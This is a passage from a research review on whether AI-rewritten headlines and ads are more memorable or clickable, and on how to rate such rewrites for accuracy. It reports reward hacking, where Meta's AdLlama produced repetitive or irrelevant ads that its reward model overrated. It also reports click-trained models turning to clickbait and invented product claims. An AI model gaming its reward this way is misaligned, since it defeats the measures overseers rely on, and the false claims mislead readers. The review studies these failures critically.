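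Clark and colleagues explain this by proposing that memories are noisy. People store a sentence imperfectly, and if many others mean nearly the same thing, the memory could match any of them. This fits their data on false alarms, in which people were more likely to "recognise" a new sentence when they had already seen one that had a similar meaning or shared an important word with it. A distinctive text can therefore improve d' through more hits or fewer false alarms. *The role of speech style, frequency, and density in recognition memory*, a study of spoken words, suggests that both happen.

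If texts are memorable because they stand out, their memorability depends on what surrounds them. Simpson and colleagues argue that it depends on little else. They simulated memory tests on 1,600 imaginary items with random features, so no item could be memorable in itself. Some items still did consistently better, and these tended to be the ones least like the rest. When they tested people on pictures, they reversed the rankings by changing which pictures appeared together. An earlier experiment that they cite is evidence against so strong a view. Photographs of amusement parks kept roughly the same memorability ranking (a correlation of 0.60) whether people saw them among other amusement parks or among houses, pastures and mountains.

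Nobody knows how far this carries over from pictures to headlines, but it matters a lot for automatic rewriting. An editor can make one headline stand out by wording it unusually. If a thousand editors give the same model the same prompt, their headlines will start to resemble each other, and the advantage should shrink. *Voice Under Revision* found that models push different writers' personal stories towards a similar style.

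### Recognising a text and recalling it

All these scores measure recognition, and wording that helps people recognise a text may do little to help them recall it. Georgiou and colleagues tested both recognition and recall on eight stories of 18 to 130 clauses, with about 200 people reading each story. Half the readers retold the story, and the other half judged whether individual clauses had been in it. A language model wrote the stories and the false clauses, which had to be plausible enough that readers couldn't reject them on style alone.

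When the researchers shuffled a story's clauses so that it made little sense, people recalled far less of it but recognised its clauses about as well as before. Even in the intact stories, people recognised the most often recalled clauses at a rate less than 15 percentage points above the least recalled ones. People mostly recalled the clauses closest in meaning to the story as a whole, and they tended to summarise long stories. A reader might therefore recognise a colourful phrase from a headline but be unable to say what the story was about.

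Unusual wording also seems to matter less for recall. *Exploring word memorability* (Madan, 2020) compared 20 properties of 1,638 words with how often people recalled them. The best predictors were whether the thing named is alive, whether it is useful for survival and how large it is. In *Prioritizing meaning*, participants recalled slightly less than a third of the sentences they had studied. They did better on sentences the experimenters had marked as high-value, but an unexpected last word made no detectable difference. A headline that convinces readers the news matters to them might work in the same way as the high-value mark, though a reader's own interest differs from an experimenter's label.

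### Asking a model what people will remember

A language model can only aim for memorable wording if it has usable information about what people remember. *To Words and Beyond* tested whether models have this information by asking them to rate the memorability of words and sentences from the repeat-detection studies from 0 to 1, with a prompt that explained what high and low scores meant. The ratings had essentially no correlation with human memory, and adding three worked examples to the prompt didn't help.

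After fine-tuning on 625 sentences with their human scores, the models' ratings explained 45% to 49% of the variation among the remaining sentences. A simple formula based on how distinctive a sentence's meaning is and how memorable and common its words are explained 32%. Some of the variation is due to chance. In Clark and colleagues' data, the scores from two halves of the participants correlated at only 0.56, which implies that even a perfect predictor could explain only about 72% of the variation. The fine-tuned models therefore explained about two thirds of the variation that could be predicted.

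GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 are well behind current models, so a newer model might do better without training. A model could also, in principle, write distinctive sentences without being able to rate them. But these results give no reason to trust a model's rating of how memorable its own rewrite is. Training on human scores may help, since a few hundred were enough to produce a decent predictor.

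### Adding "you" and "we" to headlines

Most of this research compares texts that already differ in content. To learn whether rewording helps, researchers have to change the wording of a text and test memory for both versions. *Headlines You Won't Forget* (Meyer, Abel and Roth, 2026) did this by inserting pronouns that address the reader directly into headlines. Across three experiments, 240 participants made 7,680 memory judgments. The effects were mixed and varied with the headline's topic and how the pronouns were inserted. Crowd workers also rated the rewrites, but those ratings don't measure memory.

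This is the most direct evidence on whether rewriting a headline makes it more memorable, and it doesn't support a general rule to "say you". One possible reason, based on the research on distinctiveness, is that "you" and "we" are among the most common words in English, and adding one barely changes what a headline means. The lowest-scoring example sentence in *To Words and Beyond* is "We want to make it better", at 0.56. One sentence can't establish the effect of pronouns, but it does show that a bland sentence can use direct address and still score low.

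Topic plausibly matters too. The words "your school bus" make the news seem relevant only to readers with children. If direct address works by making people feel that a story concerns them, it should help with some topics and readers and do nothing for others.

How a pronoun is inserted could matter for a simpler reason. Adding one often changes other parts of the wording. "Council delays vote on your school bus budget" adds only the word "your". "Your school bus money: councillors put off decision" adds the same word but also replaces "delays", "vote" and "budget" and reverses the order. If people remember the second version better, those other changes may be the whole reason.

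The differences between topics should be replicated before anyone relies on them, because each topic accounts for only a fraction of the 7,680 judgments. As a rough illustration, if half the judgments concerned headlines people had seen before, split evenly between originals and rewrites, there would be 1,920 for each. With a hit rate near 80%, chance alone could produce a gap of 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Dividing the judgments among four topics would double that margin to about five points for each topic, as large as the gain in hits in the worked example above. The real margins would be wider, because judgments by the same person or about the same headline tend to be alike.

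### Training a model to write memorable advertisements

In *Long-Term Ad Memorability*, SI, Singh and colleagues (2023) collected memory scores for advertisements, trained a model to predict them, and used its predictions to train another model to write new advertisements. They report that the new advertisements have 44% higher memorability scores than the originals.

The human data, called LAMBDA, come from 1,749 people and 2,205 video advertisements for 276 brands. Each participant watched 11 videos and, one to three days later, picked out the brands they had seen from a list of 20 and described the advertisements they remembered. The average memorability score was 67.5%, with a standard deviation of 13.6 points.

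The delay is an improvement on tests that last a few minutes. The paper calls its main measure "brand recall", but participants chose from a list, which tests recognition, and they recognised brand names rather than wording. They also did better with brands from sectors whose products they used. The correlation between a brand's relevance to the participants and their memory for it was 0.53, so a high score may reflect the brand as much as the advertisement.

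The predictor, Henry, uses frames from the video and written descriptions of its scenes, colours, emotions and speech to produce a score from 0 to 99. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with the human scores, or 0.42 for brands left out of its training. GPT-3.5, given ten examples, had a correlation of 0.06, which is consistent with the failure of prompting in *To Words and Beyond*. The paper gives three different figures for how well the participants agreed with each other (0.77, 0.61 and 0.55), so it is hard to say how close Henry comes to the best possible result.

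The training method, SEED, works as follows:

1. Collect 5 million advertisements from social media and use a small language model to remove unsuitable ones.
2. Have Henry score the rest, and keep those that score above 65.
3. Fine-tune a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on these and on high-scoring advertisements from LAMBDA. The model learns both to predict an advertisement's score and to write its scenes and dialogue from a title, a brand and a length in seconds.

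The model never receives the original advertisement, so this is not quite rewriting. It produced scripts with descriptions of each scene, and the researchers compared the scripts' scores with those of the originals. The table groups the originals by how memorable they were.

| Writer | Originals with low scores | Medium | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained with SEED | +89% | +31% | +12% | +44% |
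| GPT-4 with five examples | +48% | +18% | −13% | +17.6% |
| GPT-3.5 with five examples | +35% | +5% | −31% | +3% |

The 44% is the simple average of the three groups, and most of it comes from the advertisements with the lowest original scores. All three writers improved the weak advertisements the most, and the GPT models made the strong ones worse. A writer who always produced advertisements of the same average quality would show this pattern too, because they would usually be better than the weak originals and worse than the strong ones. The 12% gain over strong originals is harder to explain this way, so it is more impressive than the 44%.

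However, none of these gains was measured by testing people's memory. SI and colleagues acknowledge that a true test would need another study like LAMBDA, which they considered too expensive. The scores instead came from a version of Henry trained on all the LAMBDA data, including the part normally set aside for testing. The model had also been trained on advertisements that Henry scored highly. The paper is inconsistent about whether the same version of Henry was used both times. According to the text, the version used to choose the training examples was not trained on the test advertisements, but according to a caption, it was.

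A high score from Henry is some evidence that people will remember a script, but much weaker evidence than the 44% suggests. If Henry were as accurate on the new scripts as on real advertisements, a script that it scored one standard deviation above another would on average score 0.55 standard deviations higher on human memory, or about 7.5 points. For a brand that Henry had not seen, the difference would be under 6 points. Even these estimates are probably too high, because the training favours whatever Henry overrates along with whatever people remember. When the researchers trained on 2 million unfiltered advertisements instead, the average score fell to 7% below the originals. This confirms that the filtering steers the model towards scripts that Henry scores highly, which may or may not be the ones people remember.

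In one of the other checks, the researchers measured how probable the models found real LAMBDA advertisements, which people had scored for memorability. Before training, a base model gave slightly lower probabilities to the memorable advertisements than to the forgettable ones. After training, it gave much higher probabilities to the memorable ones. The training therefore probably taught the model something about what memorable advertisements look like, though it could have learned much of this from the brands. Whether people would remember the advertisements it writes remains untested.

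Twenty non-experts and three advertising professionals compared the finished scripts with the originals. They chose the SEED version about 60% of the time and GPT-4's version about 42% of the time. People can barely predict what others will remember, so these choices are evidence only of which scripts they preferred.

The training also included no fact-checking. One script calls the gymnast Suni Lee "Sunisa Manado". Another, for a supermarket's ice cream, promises "a fraction of the calories" and says the product now comes in a roll, though the model had received only the title "GreenWise Ice Cream Scoop from Publix". An invented product feature might well be distinctive, and a memorability predictor isn't designed to penalize false claims.

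### From the laboratory to a news feed

A memory experiment can isolate the effect of wording. If researchers randomly assign readers to versions and show everyone the text for the same amount of time, a reliable difference in d' must come from the text. Click data can't isolate this effect, because people who click on a headline also spend longer with the story.

The experiments also differ from ordinary reading because every item gets equal attention. In a repeat-detection task, each item appears alone on the screen, and participants know they have to remember it. Someone scrolling through the news skips most headlines and expects no test. A rewrite that works by catching the eye would gain nothing in the laboratory, where people look at every headline anyway. People may also remember a rewrite well after studying it for a second, yet it may have no effect on those who scroll past. SI and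 colleagues criticise earlier memory tests as unnatural for much the same reason, but their own participants had to answer questions between videos to prove they were paying attention. Even so, 15% failed to recognise a video they had watched earlier in the same session.

Four minutes is long enough to separate memorable sentences from forgettable ones, but news matters to people for days or years. When SI and colleagues trained Henry only on short-term tests and had it predict the LAMBDA scores, the correlation was just 0.18. Some of that gap must come from the material, since the short-term tests used pictures and brief clips of everyday actions rather than advertisements. Still, such a low correlation is a poor basis for assuming that a headline people remember after four minutes will be remembered the next day.

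Recognition may be enough for an advertiser who wants people to notice a familiar name in a shop. But a newspaper that wants to find out whether readers have learned the news would need to mix source texts and rewrites in an ordinary feed, say nothing about memory, and ask readers some days later what had happened.

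## Click experiments with real audiences

In a click experiment, people come across headlines while using a website for their own purposes, and they usually don't know that anyone is comparing versions. This avoids one weakness of memory experiments, but the experimenters learn little about each reader beyond whether they clicked. Much of the public evidence also comes from a single website.

### The Upworthy archive

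Upworthy set out in 2012 to find large audiences for "stuff that matters", and it tested several versions of the preview for every article. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) published the results of 32,487 of these tests, which ran from January 2013 to April 2015. The 150,817 versions tested were displayed about 538 million times and clicked 8.2 million times, an average click-through rate of 1.52%. Some versions differed in their images, so Ye and colleagues kept only the 17,681 tests that compared headlines alone. The click-through rate in those tests was 1.35%.

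When someone opened a page, Upworthy's software picked one version at random, placed it in a sidebar or at the foot of the page, and recorded whether the reader clicked on it. Editors watched the results come in, stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough, and usually published the winner. They didn't set a fixed sample size or use a proper test of statistical significance.

Many people counted as viewers in the Upworthy archive never scrolled down far enough to see the headline, so the click rates understate its appeal to those who did. This affects all versions alike, so comparisons between them are still fair. A bigger limitation is that the archive has no plain headlines for comparison. Upworthy's writers tested only versions they thought would do well, so most tests compare one catchy headline with another.

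Luck also accounts for much of the winner's lead in any single test. If four equally good headlines each have a true click-through rate of 1.5% and each appears 3,600 times, the one with the most clicks will show a rate of about 1.7%, a 14% gain due entirely to chance. Researchers who want to study wording therefore have to pool thousands of tests.

For part of the period, the tests weren't properly random. In *Author Correction*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) reported that the problem may have affected 7,004 tests (22% of the total) between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. The software chose versions at random, but the site also used a cache, which stores copies of pages to send them out faster. The cache seems to have sent everyone the same version for a while before switching to another. If a celebrity's fans were visiting in large numbers at the time, that version had a different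 audience from the other versions. Matias and colleagues advise researchers studying cause and effect to leave out all tests from those months.

### Wording that wins and loses clicks

A randomized test can show that one headline beat another, but not which difference between them was responsible. In one test that Ye and colleagues reproduce, a headline offering a cartoon for anyone "afraid of gay people" got 120 clicks from 4,155 displays, or 2.9%. The other headline, which told readers that having an older brother made them more likely to be gay, got 41 from 4,080, or 1.0%. Luck can't explain a gap that wide, but the headlines differ in length, in whether they offer a cartoon or a fact, and in whether they are about other people or the reader. Researchers look for features that winning headlines share across many tests, but the resulting correlations between wording and clicks don't prove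 that a particular word caused the clicks.

*Negativity drives online news consumption*, an analysis of 22,743 Upworthy tests, found that each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by about 1.0%. These changes are relative, so if the click-through rate is 1.5%, one more negative word adds about three clicks per 10,000 displays.

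*Reading dies in complexity* found that simpler headlines also tended to get slightly more clicks in tests at Upworthy and the *Washington Post*. It scored simplicity with an index that combined common words, readability, informal style and length. The correlation between the difference in simplicity and the difference in clicks was 0.055 at the *Post* and 0.022 at Upworthy, so simplicity accounted for about 0.3% of the variation at the *Post* and 0.05% at Upworthy. An editor choosing between two headlines would hardly notice this effect, but a large site might gain thousands of clicks from it over time.

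Headline length made no detectable difference at the *Post*, and longer headlines did better at Upworthy. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Keep your headlines simple, stupid* nevertheless recommends headlines with "as few words as possible". In its own example, "Meghan and Harry are talking to Oprah. Here's why they shouldn't say too much" beat "Are Meghan and Harry spilling royal tea to Oprah? Don't bet on it", which is one word shorter. The winner also creates a curiosity gap, so its simplicity may not be what attracted readers.

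A survey experiment in *Reading dies in complexity* provides stronger evidence that simplicity itself matters, because the researchers wrote complicated versions of real headlines. When the test headlines were simple, 177 of 255 people chose one of them over the other headlines on offer, compared with 113 of 254 when the same headlines were complicated. This effect is much larger than the one on the two websites, probably because editors rarely publish anything as convoluted as the researchers' versions. Professional writers who took the same test showed no preference for the simple versions, which suggests that editors may be poor judges of how much complexity deters readers.

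Evidence about curiosity gaps had long been contradictory. *When curiosity gaps backfire* lists nine earlier results. Withholding information reduced interest in three of them, increased it in two, and had no clear effect in four. To test whether a preference for moderately concrete headlines could explain the contradiction, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias scored each headline's concreteness by averaging ratings of its words. On their scale, "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" scores 1.62, and the name of any person, place or organisation automatically scores 5.

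More concrete headlines got more clicks in the vaguest 8.7% of tests and fewer in the most concrete 50.9%, with no reliable difference in between. So curiosity gaps can reduce clicks, but Upworthy's headlines were too concrete much more often than they were too vague. The researchers point out that people who dislike vague headlines may have avoided the site, so the balance could be different for other audiences.

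The table puts the Upworthy results on a common scale, where an average headline would get about 150 clicks per 10,000 displays. The last two rows compare a fairly concrete headline with a fairly vague one in the most extreme tests, so the usual effect is smaller than those rows show.

| Difference in wording | Change in clicks per 10,000 displays |
|---|---|
| One more negative word | about 3 more |
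| One more positive word | 1 or 2 fewer |
| More concrete, where all the headlines are very vague | 5 more |
| More concrete, where all the headlines are very concrete | 11 fewer |

A headline can also be concrete and still withhold the news. In the running example, "What the council just did to your child's school bus" mentions things people can picture, such as a child and a bus. It might well score higher than "Council delays vote on school bus budget", even though it leaves out the outcome. The computed scores correlated at 0.61 with people's ratings of how concrete headlines were, but nobody in the study rated how much of the story was missing.

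The papers on negativity and simplicity came out before the correction to the archive, so roughly a fifth of their Upworthy tests are probably faulty. The cache could not have favoured negative or simple headlines, so the fault more likely added noise than created these effects, but only a new analysis could confirm this. The *Post* results don't depend on the archive. *When curiosity gaps backfire* came out after the correction and began its main analysis with 17,867 tests, about a fifth fewer than the negativity paper, which suggests it left out the faulty months.

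None of these features is strong enough to serve as a formula for headlines, and even models trained on the archive struggle to pick the winner of a test. But with enough examples of what people clicked on, a language model can learn from many weak tendencies at once, including some that nobody has named.

### Training a model on clicks

The largest published attempt to do this comes from Meta, which owns Facebook. In November 2023, Meta gave advertisers a tool called Text Generation. An advertiser types a message, such as "Spend your weekend with a new book! Come visit the bookstore today", and a language model suggests rewrites. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore them, and can run up to five versions of the same ad. Facebook then favours the versions that perform best.

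The original model was the small, 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained to imitate examples of good rewrites. A larger model wrote the first examples by following instructions such as "make actionable" and "pose as a question", and human contractors later added more. These examples taught the model what a rewritten ad looks like, but they didn't include data on which rewrites people clicked on.

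In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe adding that information to produce a new model, AdLlama. Advertisers had long been able to run several texts of their own with the same image, title and target audience. The researchers turned these old ads into about 7 million pairs that differed only in their main text, and marked the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as the winner. Every text had been displayed at least 2,000 times.

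They used the pairs to train a reward model, which gives each text a score r. The scores have to predict which of two texts, y1 or y2, will win:

P(y1 beats y2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y1) − r(y2)))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the actual winners as probable as possible. Jiang and colleagues also tried training a model to predict the click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts, which matters more here.

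The finished reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it hadn't seen before, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy must be low partly because many of the winners were just lucky. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.3% and each appears 2,000 times, the better one will come out ahead only about 70% of the time, so even a perfect judge would appear to be wrong on about three such pairs in ten. A score only slightly better than guessing can still be useful, because its errors partly cancel out when the model trains on millions of examples.

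Facebook's system doesn't show the versions of an ad to randomly chosen people. It optimises as it goes, so it may show one text more often to people who click a lot, even if both texts have the same targeting criteria. The reward model could then learn to prefer wording that Facebook happened to show to those people. These errors wouldn't cancel out if they all favoured the same kind of wording.

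### Penalties for drift and length

In the next stage, AdLlama wrote rewrites, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring rewrites more likely. The training aimed to make the average of this quantity as high as possible:

r(x, y) − β · KL − α · length(y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the rewrite and r is the reward model's score. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far AdLlama's probabilities have drifted from those of its starting model, and length is the number of words or parts of words. The researchers chose β and α to weight each penalty. They added the length penalty because the model tended to write longer and longer ads.

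An example with invented numbers shows how the penalties can change which rewrite wins. Suppose β is 0.1 and α is 0.01.

| Rewrite | Score | Drift | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and short | 0.8 | 1 | 30 | 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| Odd and long | 1.2 | 4 | 50 | 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 |

The reward model scores the odd rewrite much higher than the plain one, but the training favours the plain one. This is useful because the reward model was trained on ads written by people, so its scores are least reliable for text unlike those ads.

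The penalties only partly solved the problem. As training continued, the scores kept rising, but the ads eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. The model had learned to produce wording that the reward model overrated, which researchers call reward hacking. Jiang and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgments to choose a version of the model from before the text got worse.

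The formula has no term that rewards fidelity to the original ad. The drift penalty helps indirectly by keeping AdLlama close to a model trained on sensible rewrites. But if "our biggest sale ever" attracts more clicks than "sale", the reward model will score it higher whether or not it is true. The main safeguard against false claims is the advertiser, who has to approve each text but may accept an exaggeration if it increases sales.

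### The ten-week test

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either AdLlama or the latest imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 versions of ads. The researchers compared click-through rates across all the ads each advertiser made during the test that sought an immediate response, such as a purchase or a sign-up. They included ads for which advertisers had ignored the model's suggestions, so the test measured the effect of having access to AdLlama.

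Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate than those with the other model (p = 0.0296). If the two models were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time. The rate rose from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, or two more clicks per 1,000 displays. At Upworthy's rate of 1.5%, a 6.7% gain would be one more click per 1,000. Upworthy would have had to show each of two headlines more than 200,000 times to detect a difference that small reliably.

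The size of the 6.7% gain is quite uncertain, though its direction is better established. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%. Dividing total clicks by total displays, without adjusting for each advertiser's history, gives click rates of 3.04% for the imitation model and 3.44% for AdLlama, a relative gain of 13%.

The gain may come partly from the number of ad versions as well as from better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created about the same number of ads but 18.5% more versions of them, 19.9 on average instead of 16.8. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra versions also gave Facebook's system more to choose from, and the best of five texts will usually do better than the best of four, even if the texts are no better on average.

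The test compared two language models, so it provides no evidence that AdLlama writes better ads than people do. It measured clicks, not accuracy or purchases. The researchers, all current or former Meta employees, describe purchases as the real goal but too rare to work with. Llama 2 is also far behind current models, which may write better ads from a simple prompt than the imitation model did and so have less to gain from this training. Current models might also be better at exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

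Still, this is strong evidence that a model trained on past clicks can get more clicks from a real audience. Jiang and colleagues used only one round of training, on old ads written by people. They suggest also training AdLlama on the results of its own ads, so that it could learn new kinds of wording. It would also learn directly which exaggerations people respond to.

### When training on clicks produces clickbait

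A Yale project used the Upworthy archive to study how training on clicks changes the wording of headlines. *Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2025) proposes giving the model hypotheses about what makes a headline work, so that it learns more than which headlines won.

They compare this with a standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of winning and losing headlines without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same formula for the probability of winning as AdLlama's reward model, but a headline's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability under the model to its probability before training. To predict the winners well, the model has to raise the probability of winning headlines relative to losing ones. A small β lets these probabilities change a lot from their starting values.

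*From What Works to Why It Works*, which appears to be a later version of the study, reports in its abstract that standard DPO raised the share of headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) reports that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common. The model also overused a handful of words and almost stopped using rarer ones.

Even a slight preference among readers for "shocking" can cause this. In theory, training of this kind multiplies the odds of using a word by e^(s/β), where s is the word's advantage in score. If headlines with "shocking" win 55% of their comparisons, s is 0.2. The word's share of headlines would then rise from 0.7% to about 5% with β at 0.1, or to about 28% with β at 0.05. The increase is this large because the model learns to use the word whenever it makes a headline even slightly more likely to win.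 If nearly half of all headlines used the word, though, it would no longer stand out, and its advantage could disappear.

Some of the preferences in the click data are due to chance, so a model trained on them partly learns from noise. Sudhir illustrates the effect of framing with two headlines about the death penalty. "$3 Million Is What It Takes For A State To Legally Kill Someone" got 19 clicks from 3,017 displays, and a headline about the execution of innocent people got 26 from 2,974. Sudhir's slide lists the second click-through rate as 38% higher, but the difference is only seven clicks. Two equally good headlines would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

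The alternative method first builds a set of hypotheses:

1. A language model looks at a small batch of winning and losing headlines and suggests why the winners did better. For example, they might focus on a single protagonist.
2. The researchers test whether each hypothesis improves the headlines that a model writes across the full set of training data.
3. A search program finds the combination of hypotheses that works best.
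4. The model then trains on the same pairs as before, with these hypotheses included in its instructions.

Explaining in the instructions what attracts readers should help because the model can then learn something broader than a single word from a winning headline. If the instructions say that specific details attract readers, the model can learn to be specific, and should be less likely to learn that the word "shocking" made the headline win.

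Headlines from this method contained less clickbait and hyperbole than those from standard training, and their vocabulary was more varied. Human raters preferred them in 38% of judgments, preferred the standard ones in 31.5%, and favoured neither in the rest. The advantage was largest with little training data. According to *From What Works to Why It Works*, neither penalising clickbait directly, much as Aperstein and colleagues do, nor using hypotheses from human experts improved the headlines on every measure at once.

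This is promising, but the researchers showed the headlines to raters rather than to an audience that could click on them, so the results don't establish that the new method wins as many clicks as standard training, let alone more. A headline can also avoid the word "shocking" and still mislead. One of the project's example hypotheses is that curiosity gaps attract readers, and a model that learned this well could write the misleading "What the council just did to your child's school bus".

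### Titles written by AI and by people

Neither of these projects tested a model's text against human writing on a real audience. An experiment on a large Asian short-video platform comes closer, although the model wrote titles from scratch and the researchers counted views instead of clicks. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms*, studied about 2 million people who posted videos there over two weeks in August 2023. Half of them, chosen at random, could use titles that a model suggested based on frames from the video and any text in them.

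Access to the tool increased views by 1.6% and watch time by 0.9%. When the people posting videos used the suggested titles, the gains were 7.1% and 4.1%. Except for the shortest videos, a view counted only if it lasted at least seven seconds.

The model helped mainly by supplying titles for videos that would otherwise have had none, and persuasive wording probably mattered little. The titles appear in small print in a corner of the screen, where viewers rarely notice them, but the platform's recommendation system uses them to identify what a video is about. Before the experiment, 60.7% of videos had a title. Access to the tool made a video 41.4% more likely to have one, and the system became better at predicting who would like or share it.

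Zhang and colleagues estimate that when people would have written a title anyway, using the AI's version reduced views by 37.9% and watching time by 32.6%. This estimate is less certain than the overall result, because nobody can observe what a person would have written without the tool. But it fits the paper's finding that videos did better the more people changed the suggested title, with about 9.8% more views for each 10% drop in similarity to the AI's version. People who rewrite titles may also make better videos, so the editing may not explain all of the increase.

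Models have improved a great deal since 2023, and a model that writes worse titles than people for a recommendation system might still write better headlines for readers. Brottrager (2025), in *AI in the Newsroom*, registered a trial, now in progress, that should provide more direct evidence. Run with a regional newspaper, it randomly assigns readers to articles written by journalists, by language models or by both together. Some visitors to the newspaper's site will also see headlines written by AI. The researchers plan to measure clicks and reading time until August 2027. With ten articles, they expect to be able to detect a change in clicks of about 10%, so they could easily miss an effect as small as AdLlama's.

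### What a click reveals about interest

A click shows that a particular wording in a particular place got someone to open a link, not that they were glad they did. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?* describes how headlines that misrepresent their stories disappoint readers, but only after they have clicked. A parent who opens the school bus story fearing a cut and finds only a postponed vote counts the same in the click-through rate as someone who follows every council budget. A model trained on those clicks would learn to write more headlines that worry parents.

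The absence of a click is even harder to interpret. The reader may not have seen the headline, may not have cared, or may have learned all they wanted from it. "Council delays vote on school bus budget" gives most people the whole story, so it can lose clicks because it is informative, and training on clicks would then penalize it. Serra-Garcia's finding that summaries written to inform readers got fewer clicks is consistent with informative text losing clicks in this way.

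There are better measures of interest than clicks, but each has a drawback. Counting only views of at least seven seconds excludes people who leave at once, but a misleading title can hold someone that long while they wait for what it promised. Purchases are closer to what advertisers want, but they are so rare that a test would need far more people. A newspaper could ask readers afterwards whether a story was worth their time, but only some would answer.

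A short test also can't measure how an audience changes over months. Readers who get tired of a style leave, and later tests then include mostly people who like it, so the style can seem to be doing well while the audience shrinks. Other companies can react too. As Matias and colleagues recount, many publishers copied Upworthy's headlines, and one of its founders apologised in March 2015, "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year". In 2016, Facebook announced changes to its recommendation system that made headlines in this style less visible. Upworthy's editors could not have predicted this from their click-through rates, which only compared headlines on the same day.

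## Rating the rewrites for accuracy, tone and naturalness

Someone has to compare a rewrite with its source text, and preferably with the whole story, to tell whether it is accurate, because clicks and memory scores don't measure accuracy.

### What to ask about a rewrite

Five questions cover most of what can go wrong:

- **Facts:** Does the rewrite keep the names, numbers and events, and add none of its own?
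- **Emphasis:** Does each claim get the prominence and strength it deserves?
- **Tone:** Would the rewrite leave a reader about as worried, angry or amused as the source text would?
- **Naturalness:** Does it read like something a competent writer would publish?
- **Fit:** Does it suit the subject and the people who will see it?

The questions about facts, emphasis and tone test whether a rewrite is faithful to the original. Naturalness and fit have separate questions because a faithful headline can still be clumsy or in bad taste. The table applies all five questions to the rewrites of "Council delays vote on school bus budget".

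| | (a) "Your school bus money: councillors put off decision" | (b) "What the council just did to your child's school bus" | (c) "School bus chaos as council abandons families" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Nearly all kept | Leaves out the delay and the budget | Invents chaos, drops the vote |
| Emphasis | Proportionate | Makes a postponement sound like a cut | Makes a postponement sound like a crisis |
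| Tone | Slightly more personal | Adds worry | Adds anger |
| Naturalness | Good | Good | Good |
| Fit | Good for local residents | Poor for anyone without a child on the bus | Poor for a routine budget story |

All three read naturally, so a rater who checked only the quality of the writing would have no reason to reject (b) or (c).

Whether a rewrite's tone fits depends partly on what readers might do with the information. An exaggerated headline about a film does little harm, but one about a medicine could lead someone to stop taking it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, audited 63,926 Chinese news headlines and found the most manipulation in health news, where 25.2% of headlines relied on suspense, threats or several manipulative devices at once, compared with 7.3% in finance.

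Averaging the answers into one score can hide a serious failure. If a rater scores five questions from 1 to 5, a false headline that gets 1 for facts and 5 for everything else still averages 4.2. Setting a pass mark for each question is safer.

The University of Delaware Sensify Lab (2026) used similar criteria for longer texts. Three political science experts checked seven news articles, three originals and four rewrites, for fluency, faithfulness, accuracy of tone, clarity of framing and bias before the lab used any in an experiment. Experts can't check the thousands of rewrites a model can produce in an afternoon this way.

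### How one pronoun can spoil a headline

Meyer, Abel and Roth had language models insert "you" or "we" into headlines. Even with this simple edit, crowd workers found many of the results inaccurate, unnatural or emotionally different from the original.

Some invented examples show how this can happen. Suppose the source text is "Storm kills three in coastal town".

- "Storm kills three in your coastal town" is false for anyone who lives somewhere else.
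- "We mourn three killed in coastal storm" keeps the deaths but turns a report into an expression of grief.
- "Storm kills three in coastal town, you learn" keeps the facts, but no editor would print it.

Such failures may also have muddied the mixed results of the memory experiments.

Crowd workers can miss errors too. A rater who sees only the two headlines can't tell whether a new detail came from the article or was made up. The rater also can't tell whether a change in emphasis is accurate, because the rewrite may lead with something the source headline left out but the article treats as the main point.

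### Why automatic scores miss errors

The usual automatic scores measure word overlap (ROUGE-L) and similarity of meaning, and are cheaper than human ratings. *Engagement-driven Persona Prompting for Rewriting News Tweets* (Gopalakrishna Pillai, Fokkens and van Atteveldt, 2025) uses both on rewrites of Dutch tweets.

Word-overlap metrics can score a false headline higher than a faithful one. "Council wins vote on school bus budget" shares six of its seven words with the source text, in the same order, so its ROUGE-L score is 2 × 6 / 14, or 0.86, even though it reports a victory in a vote that never took place. The faithful rewrite (a) scores only 0.27.

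Researchers developed ROUGE to compare a machine's summary with one written by a person, where shared words are reasonable evidence of shared content. In rewriting, the user has asked for different words, but a rewrite scored against its source can get a perfect score only if the text is unchanged.

The false headline would probably also score highly on similarity of meaning, because both versions are about a council, a vote and a school bus budget.

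*Voice Under Revision* gives a clearer example with longer texts. Rewritten personal stories had an average similarity to their originals of 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of stories. The paper treats this as confirmation that the models changed the stories' form and kept their content. However, the rewrites also used fewer words like "because" and "therefore", and more phrases of hindsight such as "looking back". A narrator's explanation of why something happened is part of the content, and a rewrite can lose some of that explanation and still score 0.85.

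These numbers are also hard to compare between studies. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 87% of the rewrites scored above 0.95, but it uses a different embedding model and doesn't report how unrelated texts scored. A score of 0.95 is much less reassuring if unrelated texts score 0.8 than if they score 0.2.

### Checking whether the source supports the rewrite

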